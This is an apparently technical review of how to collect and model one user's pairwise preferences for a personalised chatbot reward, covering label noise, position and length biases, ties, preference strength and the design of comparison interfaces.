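Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward, using 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset of pooled human choices. Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then measured the reward margin, which is the average score difference between the chosen and rejected responses in pairs with intact labels.

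Wu estimates that the smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 32.6% were. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, then by 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

This is roughly what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Reversing a share ε of labels at random multiplies small score gaps by 1 − 2ε, so they halve when 25% of labels are reversed. Larger gaps halve at a lower percentage. Accuracy depends only on the sign of a gap, which stays the same until half the labels are reversed, so a developer who watches only accuracy will miss a great deal of shrinkage.

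Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while the order of many individual pairs changes. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ordered 11% of test pairs differently from its uncorrupted version, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. Many changes from right to wrong must have been offset by changes from wrong to right.

Wu then reversed 30% of labels selectively. Reversing the closest pairs nearly eliminated the margin, while reversing the most clear-cut pairs left most of it. This is surprising because a wrong label on a clear-cut pair adds much more to the Bradley–Terry loss. The result may depend on how Wu measured closeness. If it holds up, it is a problem for personalised rewards, because people contradict themselves most often on close pairs, and a weak habit can most easily decide those choices.

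As the labels became less accurate, the smaller model's scores became more correlated with response length. With half the labels reversed, the labels contained no information about which response was better, yet the rank correlation between score and length reached 0.39. Random labels can't teach a model to score long responses higher, so the correlation probably came from the network itself. When a user's choices contain little information, the reward may therefore reflect tendencies that the user never expressed.

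Wu tested whether this would affect what users read by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selecting the one each reward model scored highest. Wu then used the uncorrupted model to judge the selected responses. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%, but even the models trained on useless labels gave their selections higher scores when there were more candidates.

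Random reversals are a good model of careless errors, but they represent habits poorly. If a user leans towards long answers, their errors all favour the longer answer, and these errors do more than shrink the reward gaps. The experiment also doesn't measure how many labels are wrong in practice.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward doesn't need accurate gaps between scores. If a system generates several responses and shows the one with the highest score, any reward that ranks them correctly will pick the same one. A developer could halve every score, or stretch the large gaps and shrink the small ones, and the user would still see the same response. On this view, a developer can treat the task as predicting which response wins and need not worry about whether responses given a 73% chance of winning win 73% of the time.

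The argument answers much of the worry about shrinkage, but it relies on Sun and colleagues' assumption that a rater picks the truly better response with a probability of at least 50%, and that this probability depends only on the true gap between the responses and rises as the gap grows. A rater who is merely careless satisfies this assumption, as does one with a constant bias toward one position, once random placement averages out the bias. But a user who relies on length as a shortcut may usually pick a longer, worse response, and a reward that predicts those choices perfectly will rank the two in the wrong order. If a rater's preferences form a cycle, there is no correct order for the reward to recover.

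The size of the gaps between scores also matters in the usual form of RLHF, where a penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Suppose three responses are equally likely at first and have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With a penalty weight of 1, the best possible trained model produces them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the fit has shrunk the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, the figures become 51%, 31% and 19%, so the user gets weaker personalisation. Halving the penalty would fix this, but the developer would have to know how much the scores had shrunk for that user.

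The argument also doesn't hold for a reward made of several parts. A developer who combines a weight for accuracy with a weight for brevity needs their relative sizes to be right. If one shrinks more than the other, the reward can reverse the order of responses that differ in both accuracy and brevity, as in the example of the user who overlooked half the errors.

### Fitting a person's habits along with their preferences

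The remedies for position and style can be combined in a single model for each person:

log-odds of A over B = reliability × (reward of A − reward of B) + order term + style terms

The reliability number measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. Together with the order and style terms, it gives the developer at least three more numbers to estimate from perhaps 20 choices. Partial pooling makes this more practical by pulling each estimate from the person's own data towards the average of other people, more strongly when the person has made few comparisons. If people's true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the person's own estimate has standard error e, that estimate gets a weight of τ² / (τ² + e²), and the average gets the rest.

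For an order term, e is about 0.5 after 20 comparisons and 0.22 after 100, which gives these weights:

| How much order habits vary between people (τ) | Weight on own data, 20 comparisons | Weight on own data, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 83% |

Suppose people's order terms average 0.1 with τ at 0.5, and one user's is 1.5. After 20 comparisons, the partially pooled estimate will be about 0.8 on average, so the model corrects roughly half of this user's habit. Pooling helps a typical user more, because it keeps a chance run of left-hand clicks from producing a large order term. Eldagla and colleagues similarly penalise personal deviations, which pulls each person's weights towards the population's. PReF's penalty pulls each person's weights towards zero instead, so a user with little data appears indifferent rather than average.

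Researchers who work with paid annotators have tried several such terms. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 model called FactorBT, in which a worker sometimes judges the items and sometimes responds only to irrelevant cues such as position. The share of cue-driven choices and the sensitivity to each cue differ between workers. FactorBT can therefore describe a rater who sometimes accepts the first response without reading the second, which a fixed order term can't. Another model, BARP, adds a bonus specific to each worker for items from a particular group, and a developer could treat long responses as such a group.

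Shejole and colleagues estimate each worker's reliability together with the items' scores. Reliability is a number between −1 and 1 that multiplies the gap between two items' scores. A perfect worker gets 1, someone who clicks at random gets 0, and someone who deliberately gives wrong answers gets −1. The method alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the scores, using the latest estimate of the other each time. It raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 79.0% to 79.2% on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, and from 68.0% to 69.6% on a smaller set of judgements about which passage was harder to read. The gains were much larger after the researchers added fake workers who clicked at random or lied. In simulations without dishonest workers, methods that estimate reliability did slightly worse than simpler ones when data were sparse.

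The main difficulty in using this method for a personalised reward is that it assumes everyone shares the same scores. That's reasonable for judgements of age, but a user who consistently likes short answers in a population that likes long ones would get a negative reliability, as if they were lying. Someone with unusual but steady tastes would look like someone choosing at random. The developer could give each person their own scores instead, but then reliability has no separate meaning, because doubling a person's reliability and halving all their score gaps leaves every prediction unchanged. Shen and colleagues solve the same problem by requiring each person's weights to add up to one. This determines the balance between qualities but can't show whether a weak preference comes from mild taste or careless choosing.

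Web search has a method of correcting for where users look. Search engines learn from clicks, but users can click only on results they have looked at, and some look further down the page than others. The standard correction divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that position, so a click on a result that people rarely reach counts for more. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that using the average user's probabilities gives biased results when different kinds of users type different queries. Using each user's own probabilities removes this bias, but if someone looks at the fifth result 5% of the time, a single click there counts as 20 clicks, and a few such clicks can dominate the data.

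Their solution is to average the probabilities over the people who typed the same query. On a million simulated searches, the quality of the top five results was 0.677 with average probabilities, 0.690 with individual ones and 0.706 with the new method, compared with 0.713 for a system trained on expert ratings. But Niu and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on which results are relevant, and a personalised reward can't assume that. Their simulation sorts users into ten types, from those who barely look past the first result to those who read everything. If raters of AI responses also fall into a few types, a developer could learn the types from many people and then only need to work out which one a new user belongs to.

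### Two people who make the same choices

All these corrections depend on the pairs the person has seen. Shen and colleagues show that choices give no direct evidence about differences that never appear between the two responses. If every long response a person sees has headings and every short one has none, the data can't show whether the person likes length or headings. Showing long responses without headings would solve that problem, but varying the pairs can't answer every question.

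Ana likes long answers, and each extra 100 words is worth 0.5 to her. Ben cares only about accuracy but uses length as a shortcut for judging it, so each extra 100 words also raises his opinion of an answer by 0.5. Ana and Ben have the same choice probabilities for every pair of answers.

If the developer puts the whole 0.5 in the reward, the system can gain 2 points by adding 400 words of padding. Ana is better off by 2, but Ben gains nothing and has more to read. If the developer puts it all in the style term, the reward is right for Ben but ignores what Ana wants, and an even split is wrong for both.

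Partial pooling can't distinguish Ana from Ben either. If a study found that 60% of people with this pattern of choices were using length as a shortcut, the developer would have a better guess, but it would be the same guess for Ana and Ben. The developer couldn't tell them apart even with a million more choices of the same kind.

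## Changing how comparisons are collected

Changing what raters see or are asked can supply information that more comparisons of the same kind can't. For example, no number of ordinary choices can distinguish Ana from Ben, but if a developer showed them the two answers with the errors marked, Ben would stop favouring the longer answer and Ana wouldn't. Some of these changes require no extra effort from the user, while others double the time a comparison takes.

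### Balancing positions and repeating pairs

The easiest change is to balance how often the longer response appears on each side, rather than placing it by coin flip. The developer can put the longer response on the left in exactly 10 of a user's 20 comparisons, in shuffled order. A habit of picking the left then can't be mistaken for a preference for length, as happens with some users when a coin flip decides placement.

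Headings, tone and the AI model behind each response are worth balancing too. No arrangement of 20 pairs will balance everything, but software can draw a thousand random arrangements and keep the most even one. It can't balance quality, because nobody knows in advance which response the user will like. Even with balancing, a strong order habit still shrinks the fitted gaps, so the Bradley–Terry model needs an order term.

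Showing a pair again with the responses swapped gets round the problem of unknown quality. If the user picks the left response both times, or the right response both times, they have chosen a different response the second time. With an order term δ for the left-hand response, the Bradley–Terry model gives

chance of left both times / chance of right both times = exp(2δ)

Showing a user the same pair twice, with the sides swapped, lets the analyst estimate δ, the user's bias toward the left, without knowing anything about the responses, because the score gap cancels out. When δ is 1, the user picks the left side both times about seven times as often as the right side both times. But repeats in which the user picks the same response again don't help estimate δ by this method, and every repeat takes the place of a new pair. The user may also remember the first choice and stick to it, so it helps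 to leave other comparisons, or some days, in between.

### Letting people answer "no preference"

A user who has to choose will sometimes guess, and guesses may favour one side. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) studies this problem in perception experiments, where people judge which of two stimuli is stronger. In the model, people pick the first or second stimulus when the difference seems large enough. Otherwise they are undecided, and they guess if there is no "undecided" button.

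For example, suppose a user prefers A on 50% of occasions, prefers B on 20% and has no preference on the other 30%. If the user clicks on the left whenever they have no preference, A wins 80% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. The average is 65%, and a fit without an order term gives a score gap of 0.62. If the user has a third button for "no preference", they pick A 50% of the time and B 20% wherever A appears, so there is no position effect. Leaving out the "no preference" answers, the odds for A are 5 to 2, which is a score gap of 0.92.

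García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found in simulations that adding a third option, declaring a tie, gave more accurate estimates. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) makes a similar case for AI responses. If people pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie, the fitted reward misstates how strong their preferences are.

Both arguments assume that the position effect comes from guessing. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared the indecision model with a simpler one, in which a shifted cut-off biases every judgement. The simpler model fitted better in 18 of 19 sets of judgements that showed a significant bias. If people who compare chatbot answers behave similarly, a "no preference" button will remove only part of the position effect.

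People also report preferences between things that are meant to be identical. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) gave consumers "placebo pairs" of supposedly identical crisps, orange juices or cookies. Most reported a preference, although they could have answered "no preference". Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call this finding well established and develop tests that use placebo pairs as a baseline. Placebo pairs are harder to make from text, because a reader will notice that two answers are identical. Two light rewordings of the same answer might work, as long as the user is indifferent between them.

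Visitors to Chatbot Arena often declare ties. *TODO* (2024) reports that 29.4% of the comparisons in one dataset from the site were ties. At that rate, 20 comparisons would yield about 14 choices. A tie still suggests that the two scores are close, but how close depends on why the user declared it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties are more common between evenly matched AI models, with a median rate of 21.1% among the closest pairs. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the query's difficulty and subjectivity predict a tie better than the closeness of the models' ratings does.

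The two findings are compatible, but the second points to a risk in using ties to train a personalised reward. A user may click "no preference" between two correct answers to a sum because the question has only one correct answer, or between two long answers about tax law because they can't tell which is right. Neither tie is good evidence that the user is indifferent between the two writing styles. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell" would help, but would give the user one more thing to think about.

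### Asking how strong the preference is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that choices are the wrong kind of data because how often people choose a response doesn't show how much they care about the difference. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are near 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

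They also prove that no method that uses only choices can always find the AI model a person likes best. In the proof, two people agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree on which prompts matter. So their choices are identical, yet one prefers the AI model that does well on the first prompt and the other prefers the model that does well on the second.

One remedy is to ask how much the rater would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave hypothetical amounts for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. At that rate, a user would complete one or two fewer comparisons in the time that 20 would otherwise take.

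Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new amounts with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on choices, but only the first model had learned to predict amounts of money, so this mostly shows that the labellers' answers weren't pure noise. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley–Terry because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. However, Bradley–Terry assumes that distribution for the random variation within one pair and makes no assumption about how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

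A smaller experiment is more convincing. Labellers compared two AI models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on the choices. The labellers may have had their amounts in mind when they gave the overall verdict, which would make training on amounts look more accurate than it is.

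The extra question helps most when preferences are clear. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice shows only which response made the better impression at that moment. Suppose users could instead report the exact difference between the two impressions, and the analyst knew how much those impressions vary. For a true gap of 2, 20 such reports would give as precise an estimate as about 63 choices. For a gap near zero, they would match only about 27. Real answers are much cruder, but even "slightly better" and "much better" seem to carry information, since people in the memory study repeated the weaker choices less often.

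Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models trained on the HelpSteer2-Preference data did much better when the loss gave more weight to stronger preferences. However, they used a benchmark to test a reward model trained on many people's pooled judgments, and people use words such as "much" differently when they rate how strong a preference is. Data from a single user avoids this problem if that user means the same thing by "much" throughout.

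A system that only picks the best of several answers to one prompt doesn't need to know how strongly the user prefers one answer to another. That strength matters when training for one kind of prompt makes the answers to another kind worse, because the developer then has to know which kind the user cares about more.

### Changing what people read

Matching the length of the two responses keeps length from influencing the choice. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) excluded pairs that differed by more than 30 words for this reason. Unlike style control after collection, matching doesn't require guessing the right curve for the effect of length. But matched pairs can't show how long a user likes answers to be. A developer who wants a reward model for each user could match most pairs and add a few that differ only in length.

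Matching also limits which pairs can be used. If the developer instead has an AI system trim the longer response, the system may cut an example or caveat that the user would have liked.

Showing responses as plain text keeps headings, bold type and emoji from influencing the user's choice, just as matching responses by length reduces the influence of length. This suits a developer who wants to know which content a user prefers, but it doesn't reveal the user's formatting preferences. It can also make a table or a piece of code hard to read, which would bias the user against responses that need one. The reward model should receive the same plain text that the user saw, or it may attribute the choice to formatting that wasn't on the screen.

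Shi and colleagues address the separate problem of skimming. Their interface uses GPT-4 to break each response into short claims, each containing one piece of information. It shows the less relevant claims in paler grey and draws links between similar claims in the two responses. The user can still read the full text.

They tested it with 160 people, each of whom judged five pairs with the ordinary layout and five with the new one. The new layout raised agreement with the existing labels from 61.6% to 66.3% (p = 0.03) and added 18 seconds per comparison. Excluding people who had been completely certain of their answers increased the gain to 6.4 points.

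The labels came from other people, so people scored well by choosing as others chose. That's reasonable if one response really is more helpful, but a personalised reward is supposed to capture the cases where the user disagrees with everyone else. The grey type could reduce such disagreement, because a language model decides which claims look important. The experiment used only ten pairs, all similar in length, so it can't show whether splitting stops people from using length as a shortcut. Shi and colleagues say that the method doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence.

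### Rating one response at a time

If users rate one response at a time, they can't favour a response for being on the left or be swayed by a decoy shown beside it. Ratings can't form a cycle, although this only hides circular preferences. They can also show that both responses were bad, which a choice between them can't. The usual objection is that people use rating scales inconsistently and find comparing easier.

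Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested that objection on 720 prompts, each with two responses. Thirty-three graduate students rated the responses they were given on a scale of 1 to 5. At another time, with the items reshuffled, they chose between the same responses, with "no preference" allowed. Two students judged each item, and their choices were no more reliable than their ratings. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the choices, counting how strong each preference was.

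For a personalised reward, the more interesting comparison is between a student's choices and their own ratings. A student's choice matched the order of their ratings 60% of the time, counting ties as a third answer. Two different students who both made choices agreed 59% of the time. So on this measure, one student's answers differed between formats about as much as two students' choices differed from each other.

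Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that ratings and choices measure different things. But nobody did the same task twice, so they can't separate the effect of the format from people's ordinary inconsistency, which is large. Coarse ratings add to the mismatch between ratings and choices, because someone who gives two responses a 4 may still prefer one when they appear together, and that counts as a disagreement.

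The ratings also helped explain why students chose the response labelled A 43% of the time and B 37%. The A responses had received slightly higher marks when they appeared alone, so at least part of the difference came from quality rather than a position effect. A developer could make the same check with a few ratings of single responses.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by choosing between them and by rating them. Agreement on the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher with choices (0.795) than with ratings (0.697). The experts made 45,900 choices and only 3,750 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that choices kept their advantage when the numbers were equal. Without some ratings to fix the scale, though, two ways of turning the choices into scores gave noticeably different results. The findings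 may not carry over to long AI responses, because comparing two paintings takes seconds, while comparing two long answers can take minutes.

Wang and colleagues found that the two formats trained reward models about equally well, with benchmark scores of 92.7 and 93.0. A model trained first on ratings and then on choices reached 93.7. For one user, a sensible mixture is to ask for choices and occasionally add a rating, mainly to learn whether the chosen response was any good.

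### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose so that their choices fit the model. The changes described above all leave people to choose in their own way.

Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts one point, or two on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long.

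The researchers considered two rules for comparing paths. One counts the points earned so far, and the other, called regret, counts the points lost compared with the best possible play. Suppose one path collects a coin and ends six moves from the destination, while another from the same start collects nothing and ends two moves away. The first path has one more point so far, but the second will finish three points ahead. Each rule applies the logistic curve to the difference between the paths, so both are Bradley–Terry models, with different scores.

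Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions:

- Showing the quantity. The screen displayed each path's points or its regret, without telling people to use it. The groups had 39 people (points), 43 (regret) and 42 (no numbers).
- Training. People learned to calculate one of the quantities, practised on pairs with feedback, and then answered a question that named it. Each group had 10 people, including a control group.
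- Rewording the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| Intervention | Points so far | Regret |
|---|---|---|
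| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then choosing in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the quantity worked for both rules, but it requires knowing the reward that the developer is trying to learn. Training also worked for both rules in the original game. People trained on the points rule still followed it in a new space-themed game, but regret training had no effect there. Participants trained on regret found it harder to stay focused, and the researchers blame fatigue. Rewording the question significantly changed choices only for the points rule. In another version of the game, with tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, new wordings produced no significant shift towards the intended rules, and one shifted choices towards the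 wrong rule.

Closer conformity usually led to better rewards. A vehicle was more likely to drive almost perfectly when it followed a reward fitted to the steered choices than when it followed one fitted to the control group's choices. The exception was training on points so far, which raised conformity by 22 percentage points but still gave comparatively poor rewards. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the rule, which can leave the reward underdetermined.

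The significance tests overstate how certain the smaller experiments' results are, because they treat hundreds of choices as the sample when only nine or ten people per group made them. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment, mostly for failing checks that they understood the game and were paying attention. Training also roughly doubled the length of the session.

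There are good reasons to doubt that these results transfer to chatbot answers. The participants judged paths in a game and never read AI text. The researchers had also taught everyone the same rewards, so they could check each choice against a known answer, but they would have no known answer for a user's taste in prose. The two rules differ only because more moves follow a path. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most training of language models concerns single responses, where the rules largely coincide, and they expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks. They did not try to reduce cycles, position effects or reliance on length.

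A more basic objection is that training people to fit a model changes what the developer is measuring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the reward stays fixed and only the way people turn it into choices changes. That is a fair reply for their game, where the points are given. But when the trained participants were asked how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), the average was 6.3 for the regret rule and only 4.2 for the rule based on points so far. Many people were following the points rule without much believing in it, so a developer who saw only their choices would have wrongly taken them as the participants' own preferences.

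When collecting comparisons of chatbot answers, it helps to distinguish instructions about how to judge from instructions about what to value. Asking users to read both answers to the end, or to say when they can't tell which is better, doesn't change their preferences. Telling them to ignore length would make their choices easier to fit, but it would erase Ana's preference along with Ben's shortcut. Even a neutral-sounding question can influence people's choices, as the rewording experiment shows. One way to check an instruction's effect is to fit separate rewards to choices made with and without it, and later ask users which reward's answers they prefer, without telling them which reward each answer came from.

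### How to spend 20 comparisons

Suppose a user is willing to make 20 comparisons. The developer can show 20 different pairs, or show 15 and repeat five of them with the sides swapped.

| | 20 new pairs | 15 new pairs and 5 swapped repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Covers the most prompts and qualities | Standard errors up to 15% larger |
| Consistency | No direct evidence | A very rough estimate |
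| Position bias | Order term with a standard error of about 0.5 | About the same |

The 15% is the worst case, in which the repeats add nothing to the estimate of the reward. If the reward's features captured everything the user cares about, a second choice between the same two responses would reveal as much about the weights as a choice between a new pair with the same feature differences. In practice, each pair has peculiarities that the features miss, so new pairs reveal more.

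Five repeats give little information about one person's consistency. At the 68% agreement in the memory study, a user would typically pick the same response again in three or four of the five. About one in five such users would match their earlier choice in two or fewer, compared with half of people who click at random. If a user repeats all five choices, their true rate could still be anywhere from about 50% to 100%. Swapping the responses' positions also makes the result harder to interpret. For a user with a score gap of 1 and an order term of 1, the expected agreement is about 65% if the responses keep their places and 50% if they swap.

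Swapped repeats don't help much with position bias when the developer balances or randomises positions, because all 20 new pairs already provide evidence about it. With an order term of 1, a user will pick the left response about 14 times in 20, but the chance of a statistically significant count (15 or more) is only a little over one in three. Swapped repeats are more useful when the developer can't trust the placement, for instance because one AI model's answers usually appeared on the left.

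For most users, 20 new pairs with balanced positions, a "no preference" button and a question about preference strength are therefore more useful than repeated pairs. The developer can collect repeats from other people. If 200 users each judge five swapped repeats, the resulting 1,000 judgments are enough to estimate average agreement to within about three percentage points and to measure the average order term. The same data also give a rough estimate of how much people differ, which partial pooling uses to set the weight on the next user's own 20 choices.

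Other people's repeated comparisons are a good substitute for the user's own only if those people used the same screen, judged similar prompts and took about as much care. Even then, they are a poor substitute if people's habits differ widely, because the average describes hardly anyone. The developer then needs repeats from the user, and can spread them out by adding one or two to each later batch of comparisons.
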